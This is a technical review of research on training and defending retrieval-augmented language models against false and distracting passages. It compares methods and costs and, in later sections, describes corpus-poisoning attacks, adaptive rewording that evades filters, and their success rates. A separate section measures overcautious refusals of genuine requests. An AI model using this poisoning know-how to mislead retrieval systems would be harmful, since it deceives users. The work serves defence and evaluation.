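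| Training | Llama-3-8B, subspan match | Llama-3-8B, F1 | Qwen3-8B, subspan match | Qwen3-8B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetRobust | 47.08 | 49.40 | 47.47 | 50.66 |
| RAAT | 47.50 | 49.11 | 47.94 | 50.63 |
| ATM | 48.82 | 49.80 | 49.24 | 51.54 |
| Stable-RAG | 52.34 | 52.23 | 50.27 | 52.44 |

RAAT and RetRobust are practically tied. RAAT leads by less than half a point on subspan match and trails by less than that on F1.

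ATM has a small but consistent lead over RetRobust. Its subspan score is higher for every combination of model, dataset and retriever, by about 1.75 points on average. Its F1 lead is only 0.40 points on Llama-3-8B and 0.88 on Qwen3-8B, so longer answers may account for part of the subspan gain. The lead may also come more from ATM's shuffling than from its attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the order of the same five passages often changes a model's answer, even when the gold passage stays first.

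Their own method, Stable-RAG, addresses this problem directly, without fabricated passages. It runs the model on all 120 possible orders of the five passages and groups the orders that produce similar internal states. It then generates one answer per group and uses preference tuning to favour right answers over wrong ones. If every answer is wrong and no passage contains the correct one, the model learns to reply "I don't know".

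Stable-RAG beat ATM by 3.52 points of subspan match on Llama-3-8B and by 1.03 on Qwen3-8B. The exact gaps may be unreliable, since researchers may tune their own method more carefully than its rivals. Still, making answers stable across passage orders seems to work better than adversarial training when the passages are ordinary search results. These tests, like those by Ding and colleagues, contain no deliberately false passages.

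### Mixing in false passages without an adversary

*RbFT* (Tu, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on counterfactual passages and reports those results separately, but it doesn't compare the method with distractor mixing or adversarial training.

RbFT (Robust Fine-Tuning) replaces some of a question's five retrieved passages with on-topic distractors, off-topic distractors or counterfactual passages, chosen at random. The model then trains on two tasks, labeling each passage as helpful or as one of the three kinds of noise, and answering the question correctly. The answering task is ordinary mixing with counterfactual passages included, because RbFT uses neither worst-case selection nor an attacker model.

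Tu and colleagues also trained models on each task separately, for the same number of steps. Since labelling passages doesn't teach a model to answer questions, they supplemented that task with questions paired with the original retrieved passages. The table gives exact match when counterfactual passages replace about 40% of the list or all of it:

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, 40% false | Llama-3.2-3B, all false | Qwen2.5-3B, 40% false | Qwen2.5-3B, all false |
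|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.8 | 9.0 | 30.4 | 8.9 |
| Labelling, and answering from original passages | 41.3 | 22.7 | 37.8 | 16.4 |
| Answering from damaged lists | 39.9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 21.6 |
| Both tasks (RbFT) | 44.2 | 33.8 | 40.4 | 25.1 |

In experiments on RbFT and RAAT, most of the gain came from the training examples rather than the additional training methods. When every passage was false, training the model to answer from damaged passage lists accounted for 86% of RbFT's full gain on Llama and 78% on Qwen. For RAAT, ordinary training on the noisy examples accounted for 79% of the gain.

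The main comparison is between RbFT and four defences that change how the system handles passages when it answers, such as by answering from each passage separately and combining the results. AstuteRAG, the best of the four when every passage was false, scored 19.6 with Llama and took about 17 times as long per question as the RbFT model. This is a good argument for fine-tuning over such defences, but it doesn't show whether the false passages were necessary, because no model was trained on distractors alone.

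Surprisingly, the Llama model trained with RbFT answered 33.8% of questions correctly with five false passages, while the untrained model answered only 26.5% correctly with no passages. Better recall after training can't explain all of this difference, since the trained model scored only 28.2% with five irrelevant passages. The false passages must have helped it find the right answer.

RbFT's counterfactual passages probably contained clues, like some of the altered passages in *DisentQA*. Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, rewrote real passages to replace the correct answer, and it may have missed some mentions or left related details in place. One published example is a question about the home city of the group that took over Roden Brothers, a Canadian tableware company. The supposedly counterfactual passages still include the buyer's name, Henry Birks and Sons, so a model that has learned where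 Birks had its headquarters can answer "Montreal". Llama-3.2-3B wrote both the training and the test passages, so the RbFT model could also have learned patterns in its writing.

### Random and searched changes in earlier work

Researchers compared random and adversarial examples before applying either to retrieved passages. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) replaced words with synonyms in film reviews (the SST-2 and IMDB datasets) and in paragraphs that accompany yes/no questions (BoolQ). They compared random replacements with ones that a search algorithm had found made the model perform worse.

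They also compared offline methods, which prepare the altered texts before the final training begins, with online methods, which make new ones at every step against the current model. Fang and colleagues use the same distinction to contrast ordinary training on noisy passages with adversarial training.

The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of examples that a model still classified correctly after two search algorithms had each tried to find a damaging change. Each score is the average over three training runs.

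| Training | SST-2 | BoolQ | IMDB | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts only | 80.5 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 1× |
| Offline, 12 random variants per text | 84.2 | 63.0 | 60.1 | 11.5× |
| Offline, searched variants | 84.6 | 62.3 | 54.3 | 60.0× |
| Online, worst of many random variants | 84.9 | 66.0 | 68.5 | 249.3× |
| Online, searched variants | 85.3 | 68.7 | 78.9 | 270.7× |

Random variants did about as well as offline search on two datasets and clearly better on IMDB, in about a fifth of the time. Online search did best on all three datasets, but on the longer texts it took hundreds of times as long as ordinary training. Its benefit extended to an attack using a search algorithm that the model hadn't trained against. The model trained with online search scored 81.9% on IMDB under that attack, compared with 64.1% for the model trained with offline search.

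The advantage of online search grew with the number of possible changes. An SST-2 sentence had about 28 permitted variants on average, and online search beat training on 12 random variants by only 1.1 points. The lead was 5.7 points on BoolQ, where paragraphs had roughly 10²⁵ variants, and 18.8 points on IMDB, where reviews had roughly 10⁶⁴. RAAT resembles the online method that picks the worst of many random variants, but it has only four versions to choose from. Its small lead over ordinary training on the same four is about what one would expect from this pattern. ATM has a much larger space to search, but its attacker updates only once per round instead of at every step.

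The parallel is limited because a synonym leaves the meaning of a text almost unchanged, and Ivgi and Berant checked with human readers that the right answer usually stayed obvious. A counterfactual passage changes the evidence itself, so a model may lack the information to recover the right answer however it is trained. The older result is a reason to try searching for harmful passages during training, but it doesn't show that doing so works for RAG.

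### The design of a fair comparison

None of these experiments settles whether adversarial training beats distractor mixing on false passages. A fair test would start from one model and one set of questions, and change one thing at a time:

| Training passages | What the added step measures |
|---|---|
| Distractors only | Starting point |
| Distractors and false passages, chosen at random | The value of false passages |
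| The same passages, in the proportions that the adversarial method selects | The value of a better mixture |
| The same passages, with the worst one selected at each step | The value of adapting to the model |
| New passages from an attacker that keeps training | The value of adaptive writing |

If most of the gain appeared in the second row, developers could add false passages to an ordinary training set without adversarial training. The results for RAAT and RbFT both suggest that it would, but neither experiment includes all the rows needed to confirm this.

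The methods should be compared twice, once with the same number of training questions and once with the same computing time. Distractor mixing could use the time that RAAT spends finding the worst version to train on more questions. Fang and colleagues had about 94,000 suitable training questions after filtering, so they could have trained RetRobust on 18,000 different questions instead of 4,500. Each method should also get its own search for a good learning rate.

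A different writer, following different instructions, should produce the false passages in the test, and people should write some of them. The test could also balance the kinds of passage, as Liu and colleagues do for misleading questions. Their 3,610 test questions include equal numbers of questions that assume something false, questions from a user who sincerely holds a false belief, and questions with an unrelated sentence attached.

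Each method needs several training runs because the gaps between methods are small. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a 2-point lead is unconvincing. With five runs per method, the standard deviation of the difference between the average scores falls to about 0.6 points. The test also needs enough questions. If only one of two models is correct on 10% of questions, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 0.6 points with 3,000 questions and 1.9 with 278.

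Finally, the researchers should report clean and harmful inputs separately, because an average depends on how many of each they put in the test. Suppose adversarial training gains 3 points on harmful inputs and loses 1 on clean ones, compared with distractor mixing. If f is the share of harmful inputs, the overall change is

3f − (1 − f) = 4f − 1

The net effect is positive only if more than a quarter of inputs are harmful. A test in which half the inputs are harmful would show a gain of 1 point, while a system in which 5% are harmful would lose 0.8 points. With separate scores for harmful and other inputs, operators can calculate the net effect for their own documents, and those worried about a targeted attack can look only at the score on harmful inputs.

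## What the training costs on clean inputs

A model that has learned to reject false passages may also reject true ones. Researchers look for this cost on several kinds of clean input, and each kind can reveal a different loss:

| Clean input | Example | Possible loss after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gold passage alone | The sentence about Beckham's years at Real Madrid | The model reads it less accurately |
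| Ordinary search results | The top five results for the question, good or bad | The model makes worse use of what the retriever finds |
| True passage that contradicts memory | The same gold passage, given to a model that remembers only Manchester United | The model keeps its outdated answer |
| No passage | The question by itself | The model no longer recalls the answer |
| Unrelated task | A programming problem | General ability declines |

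The third kind is the hardest because it looks just like an attack, since both involve a passage that contradicts the model's memory. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) treats them as separate problems, with the model meant to rely on its memory in one and on the passage in the other. Researchers can label the two cases in a test, but a model in use has to tell them apart without labels.

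### Gold passages and ordinary search results

In the experiment by Fang and colleagues, training on harmful passages improved the model's performance when the prompt contained only a gold passage. Llama-2-7B had an F1 score of 80.31 after gold-only training, 85.47 after training on all four versions of each question, and 87.15 after RAAT. RetRobust, which mixes in distractors, scored 80.10, only 0.21 points below gold-only training.

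This result is less surprising given that every harmful prompt in that training set also contained a gold passage. The model therefore got extra training in finding the answer in a gold passage and little in disregarding passages in general, so the result doesn't extend to training on prompts whose only passage is false. Llama-2-7B also had more room to improve than the newer models that Yang and colleagues tested. Those models already scored close to 100% with correct articles, so training could hardly raise their scores but could lower them.

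Zhu and colleagues tested ATM on lists of ten passages, of which zero to nine were fabricated. They report that it performed about as well as other leading models when there were few fabrications, and outperformed them as the number rose. This suggests that ATM has no large disadvantage on ordinary search results. Measuring any loss in performance from the training would require comparing the same model before and after the adversarial rounds on lists with no fabricated passages.

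Ding and colleagues found a loss on ordinary search results. These are their scores for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, with five retrieved passages per question:

| Training | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.80 | 66.45 |
| Gold passages only | 54.75 | 63.27 |
| RAAT | 54.41 | 62.45 |
| Variance penalty | 57.15 | 69.13 |
| RetRobust | 59.06 | 67.77 |
| Random retrieved passage | 60.62 | 68.64 |

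RAAT lowered exact match by 4.39 points. Ding and colleagues suggest that adversarial losses may interfere with learning from clean inputs when a model is already robust. But gold-only training, which uses no adversarial loss or false passages, lowered the score by almost as much.

Both methods put a gold passage in every training prompt. At test time, the top five results sometimes lack the answer, and the model has to rely on memory. Gold-only training also left out questions for which the retriever found no gold passage. A variant that kept these questions, with the top search result in place of a gold passage, scored 58.26. This explanation is tentative, because the same change made no difference to Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, and RAAT gave that model its best score on Natural Questions.

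Answer format complicates any comparison with an untrained model. The variance penalty lowered exact match by 1.65 points but raised F1 by 2.68, which suggests that some of the lost matches differed only in wording. Learning the expected format can also raise scores enough to hide a loss in accuracy. Llama-2-7B's exact match on TriviaQA rose from 4.32 before training to 51.65 after RAAT, and much of this gain probably came from learning to give short answers. On Llama-3-8B, RAAT beat the untrained model by 9 to 21 points on the other three datasets, perhaps for the same reason.

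A model fine-tuned on ordinary passages is a fairer baseline because it has also learned the format. On TriviaQA, RAAT scores 6.21 points lower in exact match and 6.19 lower in F1 than a model trained on random retrieved passages. The two drops are nearly equal, which suggests that format alone does not explain the loss.

### True passages that correct the model's memory

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) provides a direct test of whether a model rejects true corrections. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, builds on GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. The training passages come from ConFiQA, and half are true and half false. Each question goes through three steps:

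1. The model writes several answers with the passage and several without it, and earns a reward for each correct one.
2. The system treats the answers written from memory as further candidates for the prompt that contains the passage.
3. It puts all the candidates for that prompt in one pool and makes the better ones more likely when the model reads the passage.

Knowledgeable-R1 keeps memory available as a fallback by reducing the penalty for wrong answers from memory, but this also makes the model learn less from cases where memory is wrong. Suppose the pool contains four answers based on the passage and four from memory. If the passage is false and memory is correct, the rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the memory answers get an advantage of +1 and the passage answers get −1. If the passage is true and memory is wrong, the passage answers get +1 and the memory answers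 would normally get −1. But Knowledgeable-R1 multiplies negative advantages for memory answers by a factor β, which fell to 0.01 within eight training steps, so the wrong memory answers get only −0.01.

The next table compares Knowledgeable-R1 with ordinary GRPO, which trains on the same passages but only on answers written with them. "Memory wrong" means that the untrained model answered incorrectly without a passage. The paper gives some of these percentages directly, and the rest follow from its other scores. A model's accuracy on the "memory wrong" questions is (t − m·a)/(1 − m), where t is its accuracy on all questions, a is its accuracy on the questions that the untrained model answered correctly without a passage, and m is the fraction of all questions in that second group.

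| Model and questions | True passage, memory wrong: untrained | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 | False passage, memory right: untrained | GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one fact | 65.2 | 72.0 | 73.1 | 28.5 | 62.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, several steps | 58.0 | 71.6 | 67.1 | 32.5 | 57.6 | 89.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, several conflicts | 59.6 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 19.8 | 46.5 | 79.6 |
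| Llama-3.1-8B, one fact | 62.8 | 71.9 | 67.6 | 48.5 | 70.8 | 81.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several steps | 54.4 | 70.6 | 65.2 | 52.2 | 72.7 | 88.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, several conflicts | 52.9 | 74.6 | 75.5 | 37.5 | 71.4 | 75.6 |

Both methods made the models more likely to accept a true correction than they were before training, so a model can learn to resist false passages without distrusting all passages. The paper's claim of no loss on accurate passages holds against the untrained models but not always against GRPO. Models trained with Knowledgeable-R1 accepted true corrections less often than those trained with GRPO in four of the six rows, by 3 to 5 points, and more often in the other two, by about one point.

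Some of these gaps amount to only a few questions. In the third row, the percentages imply 446 questions, so the 3.1-point gap is 14 questions. The gain on false passages in the same row is 52 of 157 questions. Across all six rows, Knowledgeable-R1 loses an average of 2.6 points on true corrections and gains an average of 16.7 on false passages.

When only one of memory and the passage is right, the gain outweighs the loss if memory is the right one more than about 13% of the time. In the earlier example of a well-kept document collection, memory was the right one in 7% of these cases, so GRPO would be slightly better there.

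When the model's memory agrees with a true passage, training seems to help. The untrained Qwen model answered 86% to 94% of these questions correctly, and Knowledgeable-R1 raised this to between 95% and 98%. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that untrained models can depart from a correct memory answer even when the retrieved passages are clean. GPT-4o did so in 37.8% of cases and Llama-3.1 in 41.7%.

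The ConFiQA test probably understates how hard it is for a model to accept updated facts. A wrong answer from memory may be a guess that a passage easily overrides, whereas an outdated fact may have appeared thousands of times in the model's training data. A better test would use facts that changed after the model's initial training and include both true and false passages about them. A model that rejected both kinds would have learned only to favor its memory over the passages.

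### Genuine requests as a control

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models that act on messages, using true counterparts of false notices as controls. A false notice might ask for a payment or announce a new meeting place. The researchers fine-tuned two models to refuse 249 false notices and to take the action requested in 249 genuine ones. The control models received the same amount of training, but only on genuine notices.

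The table gives the percentage of requests that the control model carried out, followed by the percentage for the defended model. In half the tests, the model first had to rate the message's credibility. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model and procedure | Real attacks | Genuine requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, rating first | 97.2 → 27.3 | 99.5 → 96.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, rating first | 98.7 → 15.5 | 99.3 → 83.9 |
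| Llama-3.1-8B, no rating | 97.9 → 70.9 | 99.5 → 99.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, no rating | 98.7 → 43.8 | 99.5 → 99.0 |

Gemma had the strongest protection and the largest drop in performance on genuine requests when it rated the message first, which suggests that some of its refusals came from general caution. But without the rating, the training still cut its harmful actions by more than half and lowered its score on genuine requests by only half a point, so it must have learned some real difference between the two kinds of message. The drop also varied a lot between the two models, even though both trained on an equal mix of false and genuine notices.

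Kanaan and colleagues also use two separate measures when they test warnings in the prompt: how well a model's credibility ratings distinguish genuine messages from suspect ones, and how low the ratings are overall. Some prompts made Llama more sceptical of every message but barely changed its ability to tell genuine from suspect. Researchers could use the same two measures on passages to find out whether fine-tuning has made an answering model more discerning or just more suspicious.

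### Abstention, confidence and general ability

An overly cautious model could also say "I don't know" when the answer is in the passage. Under *RARE* (2025), a framework for evaluating RAG systems, a model should refuse only when neither its memory nor the passages provide the answer, so refusing with a gold passage in the prompt is always an error. The experiments on RAAT and ATM can't reveal such errors because their scores don't distinguish refusals from other wrong answers.

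There is good reason to train models to abstain more often when passages are misleading. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested three small models that had no special training in abstaining. When they answered from misleading passages, 59.6% of their answers repeated the planted falsehood and only 4.3% were correct. Developers who train models to abstain in such cases should also measure how often the models abstain when the passage is true.

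Training on noisy passages can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *NOVA* reports that its training improved expected calibration error by 10.9% on the kind of questions it trained on and by 8.0% on others. But one of its rules could make the model miss questions it would otherwise get right. When any passage is counterfactual, the model should answer as if it had no passages, because it can't tell which are true. It would then ignore any gold passage too, even for a question it can't answer from memory.

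There is little evidence on the last two kinds of clean input. The main tests of RAAT, ATM and Knowledgeable-R1 all supply passages, so they don't show whether training affects what the model can recall without them. ATM and Knowledgeable-R1 also train the model to answer from memory, which should reduce the risk of weakening recall. Kanaan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess general ability.

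Any such test would need a control, because fine-tuning can change how a model uses passages even if none are harmful. *ChipLingo* (2026) found that a model trained on chip-design knowledge began to ignore retrieved documents and sometimes did worse with correct documents than with none. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites similar evidence that instruction tuning, which trains models to follow requests, can make them rely less on a passage that contradicts their memory.

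### The comparison with image classifiers

Image classifiers trained on adversarially altered images often become less accurate on unaltered ones. One explanation is that ordinary classifiers use faint patterns that usually indicate the right label but that an attacker can easily reverse. Adversarial training stops the classifier from using these patterns, even on images where they would have helped.

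In RAG, the useful but fragile clue is that a passage supports an answer. This clue is usually right in a good collection, so a model that relies on it less will lose some correct answers. The explanation therefore applies when the prompt contains only one passage. It applies less well when the prompt also contains a gold passage, because the model can learn to compare the passages without relying on them less. This may be why Fang and colleagues found a gain on clean inputs instead of a loss.

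The limit is also stricter for single passages than for images, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat, but a well-written false passage may contain no sign of the truth.

### Reducing the cost

Experiments with Knowledgeable-R1 suggest several ways to protect true corrections. One is to restore the penalty on wrong memory answers. In the Qwen test with several conflicts, keeping β fixed instead of letting it adapt raised the score on true corrections from 69.1% to 72.7%. But it lowered the score on false passages much more, from 79.6% to 52.2%.

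Training can also reward good use of passages separately. Knowledgeable-R1 compares passage-based answers with each other as well as with memory answers, partly to avoid what the paper calls "overcorrection". Removing the comparison among passage-based answers lowered the score on true corrections by 2.2 points on questions with several conflicts and by 4.3 points on those with one fact. The paper reports that doubling the weight of the passage-based objective closed the gap with GRPO on correct passages and kept most of the advantage on false ones.

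Developers can also train on fewer false passages. Knowledgeable-R1 still beat GRPO on false passages when 99% of its training passages were true, which is encouraging for operators whose collections contain few false passages.

Examples in which the model should change its answer are important too. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024), models learned from dialogues in which another speaker argued for a right or wrong answer. Models trained only to resist mostly stopped accepting correct arguments, and those trained only to accept were generally easier to mislead. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. The equivalent in RAG would pair each false passage with a true update on a similar subject, written in the same style. *ChipLingo* uses a related mixture of correct, irrelevant and incomplete search results to restore a model's use of documents.

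The evidence is weaker for changes to the adversarial losses. A model can reduce ATM's consistency penalty by getting worse on clean lists. Developers could instead penalise the model for departing from the original model's answers on those lists, but this could preserve the original model's mistakes. In RAAT, they could cap the weight on the worst version so that it never pushes up the loss on the gold-only version. Fang and colleagues didn't test such a cap, and their model did slightly better on gold passages with the penalty than without it, so the benefit may be small.

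A check at answering time can also limit unnecessary changes. *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) keeps a model's first answer if the passage supports it and intervenes only if it doesn't. This raised scores by 12.5 points on counterfactual passages and 2.3 on ordinary ones, without training. However, the method makes models follow passages more closely, so the gain on counterfactual passages means the model repeated more of their false claims. A version for untrusted collections would have to check the answer against something other than the passage.

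## Whether the training holds against attackers who adapt

No published work appears to test RetRobust, RAAT or ATM against an attacker who optimises passages to defeat them. The available evidence comes from attacks on ordinary answering models and from defences that do not change the answering model's weights. It gives little reason to expect that training alone would withstand such an attacker, and some attacks would defeat any model that judges passages only by their text.

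### The attacker's access and knowledge

To poison a corpus, an attacker only needs a way to add text to the collection the retriever searches. The attacker might edit a public wiki, publish a page for a crawler to collect, or upload a file to a company's shared documents. Researchers usually assume the attacker can't change the user's question, the retriever or the answering model.

The danger depends on how many planted passages reach the model. If the retriever returns five passages and the attacker has planted only one, at least four are genuine. If the attacker has planted five and all of them rank highly, the model may receive no genuine passages.

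Whether the training holds also depends on what the attacker knows. A black-box attacker knows which question to target but can't inspect the system. A white-box attacker has the retriever's weights, which are often public, and can calculate which wording will rank highly. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence. If that defence is a fine-tuned answering model with published weights, the attacker can practise on a private copy.

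### Why prepared noise is a weak test

The tests of RAAT and ATM measure average scores on false passages that nobody had adapted to the finished model, but an attacker needs only one passage that works. Suppose a trained model resists 98% of the false passages that someone might write about Beckham, and the attacker tries 50 of them on a private copy. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

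1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

In practice, the attempts aren't independent, because nearly all of them may fail if the model has firmly memorized Real Madrid. But an attacker who keeps the most promising passage and improves it should need fewer attempts than one who tries passages at random.

*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Athalye and colleagues (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference. Seven relied on obscuring the gradients that attackers follow, and attacks designed for each defence broke them. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more in the same way. They concluded that researchers should test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works and can change strategy in response.

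### Measured attacks on RAG systems

In *PoisonedRAG* (2025), the usual reference point, Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question in a collection of 2.7 million. The system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions from Natural Questions. Simple countermeasures helped little. A filter for unnatural text did worse than chance at spotting the false passages, because a language model had written them fluently. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five still left the attack with a 41% success rate.

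More recent tests on Natural Questions give very different figures for undefended systems:

| Attack | Who tested it | Planted passages per question | Genuine passages in the collection | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | Zou and colleagues | 5 | 2.7 million | 97% |
| PoisonedRAG | Mohanty and colleagues | 5 | 2.7 million | 79% |
| PoisonedRAG | Qian | 1 | 361,000 | 48% |
| SilentRetrieval | Qian | 1 | 361,000 | 58% |
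| ToxicRAG | Lu and colleagues | 1 | 115–127 | 86–91% |
| Divide and Doubt | Chen and colleagues | 5 | 2.7 million | 85–89% |

Differences in experimental setup explain much of the variation. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, planted one passage instead of five and had GPT-4 judge whether the answer really endorsed the falsehood, whereas Zou and colleagues counted any answer that contained the false one. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, report the highest success with one passage, but their passage had little competition for a place in the search results, and they tested no defence. Qian's result is a better guide to what one passage can do in a large collection, although the attacker in that study had the retriever's weights.

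Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, compared their black-box attack with PoisonedRAG against eight defences. The table gives success rates on HotpotQA for an undefended system and five of the defences, averaged over three answering models:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| InstructRAG (explains which passages are useful) | 79.0% | 81.3% |
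| AstuteRAG (compares passages with memory) | 48.0% | 63.0% |
| RobustRAG (answers from passages separately) | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| ReliabilityRAG (looks for passages that agree) | 92.7% | 92.3% |
| TrustRAG (removes clusters of similar passages) | 2.3% | 29.0% |

The TrustRAG defence stopped almost all PoisonedRAG attacks, which use passages that resemble one another. When Chen and colleagues used more varied passages, attacks succeeded more than ten times as often. They didn't change their passages during the test and got no feedback from the defences, so an attacker with feedback might succeed even more often.

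The choice of retriever also makes a large difference. In a separate run on two datasets, 85.9% of the planted passages reached the top five with one retriever, and the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without a defence. With another retriever, those figures were 42.6% and 61.8%. Changing the retriever also changes the genuine passages in the prompt, so the number of planted passages may not explain the whole difference.

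### What noise-trained models have not faced

InstructRAG is the closest of these defences to noise training, because it teaches a model to separate useful passages from noise. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the version that puts worked examples in the prompt. Chen and colleagues don't state which version they used, but they list only standard public answering models, which suggests they didn't fine-tune one. *PRA-RAG* also names the model by Yoran and colleagues as a defence that lacks a quantitative robustness evaluation, but doesn't test it.

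RAAT's published scores are little evidence of how well it resists PoisonedRAG, because its test prompts always contain a gold passage. In a PoisonedRAG attack, five planted passages can displace every gold passage from the prompt. RbFT's test with five false passages matches the attack's proportion of false passages, but those passages probably contained clues to the true answer, and nobody had optimised them against the trained model.

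The training may help against adaptive attackers when some of the retrieved passages are genuine. In Ivgi and Berant's synonym experiments, training against one search algorithm also improved resistance to a different one. A noise-trained model might likewise resist one planted passage among four genuine ones better than an ordinary model does.

A first test would be easy to run because Zou and colleagues released 100 questions from Natural Questions, each with a correct answer, a false answer and five false passages. Researchers could give these to RAAT, ATM and a model trained only on distractors, placing between one and five false passages in the prompt. They could then optimise new passages to attack each finished model. Without this step, a good result might show only that the models can resist passages written in the style of PoisonedRAG.

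### Training the retriever and filtering its results

Kumar and colleagues trained the retriever to rank false passages below true ones. This lowered the attack success rate from 10.1% to 7.2% when they poisoned 10% of the data, but raised it from 6.1% to 9.1% when they poisoned 5%. Some conditions had as few as 33 questions open to attack, and the rates at 5% match two and three successes out of 33, so a single question could explain the apparent harm.

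Kumar and colleagues also added a filter that removes each passage in turn and has the model answer again. The filter discards the passage whose removal most changes the answer or most reduces the model's uncertainty. No attack succeeded in tests with this filter, but checking five passages takes six model calls. The filter can also fail when false passages agree. If two passages say that Beckham left Manchester United for LA Galaxy, removing either one leaves the other, and the answer may not change. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and haven't tested the system against PoisonedRAG.

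TriShieldRAG combines a filter for new documents, a trust score for retrieved passages and a vote among three language models. Mohanty and colleagues first tested it on PoisonedRAG's original passages, then changed only their formatting to evade the first filter. The table gives attack success:

| Dataset and defence | Original passages | Reformatted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, none | 79% | 56% |
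| Natural Questions, TriShieldRAG | 1% | 62% |
| HotpotQA, none | 89% | 86% |
| HotpotQA, TriShieldRAG | 10% | 85% |

All 500 reformatted passages for Natural Questions got past the filter. Mohanty and colleagues conclude that the system gives no protection against the adaptive attack and makes matters worse on Natural Questions. The six-point increase was stable over repeated runs, but every run used the same 100 questions.

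TriShieldRAG looks slightly better when each system is tested against the attack that works best on it. On Natural Questions, the original passages succeed 79% of the time against an undefended system, while the reformatted ones succeed 62% of the time against TriShieldRAG. The filter therefore forced the attacker to use a weaker attack on that dataset, though it made little difference on HotpotQA. A more capable adaptive attacker might make up the remaining difference.

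The first filter depended on one surface feature of the planted passages. An answering model trained on noisy passages could fail in the same way if it learned stylistic shortcuts.

### Guarantees from separate answers

Certified defences have a proven limit on what any attacker can achieve under stated conditions. In the simplest version, the model answers from each passage separately, and the final answer is chosen by vote.

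Suppose the retriever returns ten passages about Beckham's last club before LA Galaxy. Seven lead to the answer "Real Madrid" and three to "Manchester United". At worst, a planted passage replaces one supporting Real Madrid with one supporting Manchester United, making the vote 6 to 4. Two can force a 5–5 tie. The answer is therefore guaranteed against one planted passage, however well written, but not against two.

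If the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the vote is safe against r replacements as long as

2r < a − b

The guarantee means that the attack can't change the answer, even if the original vote favours a wrong one. Answering from each passage separately also makes it harder to combine facts from two passages, as many HotpotQA questions require.

RobustRAG (2024), by Xiang and colleagues, is based on this kind of isolation. Having several models vote after reading the same passages doesn't provide the same protection. When all five passages were false, TriShieldRAG's three models had an average agreement of 0.96, but the attack succeeded on 99% of questions.

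Noise training could strengthen or weaken a vote in which the model answers once per passage. Suppose four of ten passages support Real Madrid and the other six are distractors. A model that abstains on distractors gives a vote of 4 to 0, so Real Madrid still wins if an attacker replaces one passage. A model trained to use its memory on distractors, as in RetRobust, could produce a vote of 10 to 0, and Real Madrid would still win if an attacker replaced four. But if the model wrongly remembers Manchester United, that answer wins 6 to 4 even without an attack.

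PRA-RAG offers a less direct guarantee, which requires more than half of its passage groups to be free of falsehoods. It forms all 56 possible groups of three from eight retrieved passages, represents each group as a vector, and selects one near the centre of the majority. One false passage leaves 35 groups without a falsehood, but two leave only 20, so the majority condition holds for at most one false passage.

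The certificate limits how far the passages' combined vector can move, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer stays the same. For Vicuna-7B on Natural Questions, the average limit under PoisonedRAG was 1.74 radians, or about 100 degrees. A limit that large allows the new vector to be at right angles to the original, so it is weak evidence that the meaning has survived.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each retrieved passage changes the internal state of a separate language model, the encoder, and removes passages whose effects differ from the majority's. The paper proves that the remaining passages are all genuine if fewer than half of the retrieved passages are false and the encoder separates the false ones clearly enough from the rest. An operator can't easily check the second condition for passages that an attacker hasn't written yet.

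The adaptive attacker in RAGSentinel knows the whole method but has no access to the encoder. Since the defender can use a publicly available encoder, a determined attacker could test passages on several likely encoders. RAGSentinel also keeps at most about half the retrieved passages, so it could discard a recent, correct page that disagrees with several outdated ones.

### The price on clean inputs

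Tan and colleagues compared PRA-RAG and RobustRAG on Natural Questions, with eight retrieved passages and a poisoning rate of 20%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Defence | Vicuna-7B, clean | Vicuna-7B, attacked | Mistral-7B, clean | Mistral-7B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 31 | 61 | 26 |
| RobustRAG | 48 | 40 | 67 | 66 |
| PRA-RAG | 53 | 49 | 60 | 62 |

RobustRAG reduced the attack's success rate from about 45% to 8% or 9%, and PRA-RAG reduced it to 1%. On clean inputs, Vicuna-7B's performance fell by 19 points with RobustRAG and 14 with PRA-RAG, while Mistral-7B's barely fell with either defence.

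PRA-RAG lowers Vicuna-7B's accuracy by 14 points on clean questions and raises it by 18 on attacked ones, so it improves average accuracy only if attackers target more than 44% of questions (14/(14 + 18)). Few operators would face attacks on that scale, but some might accept the loss on clean questions to protect a small number of important answers.

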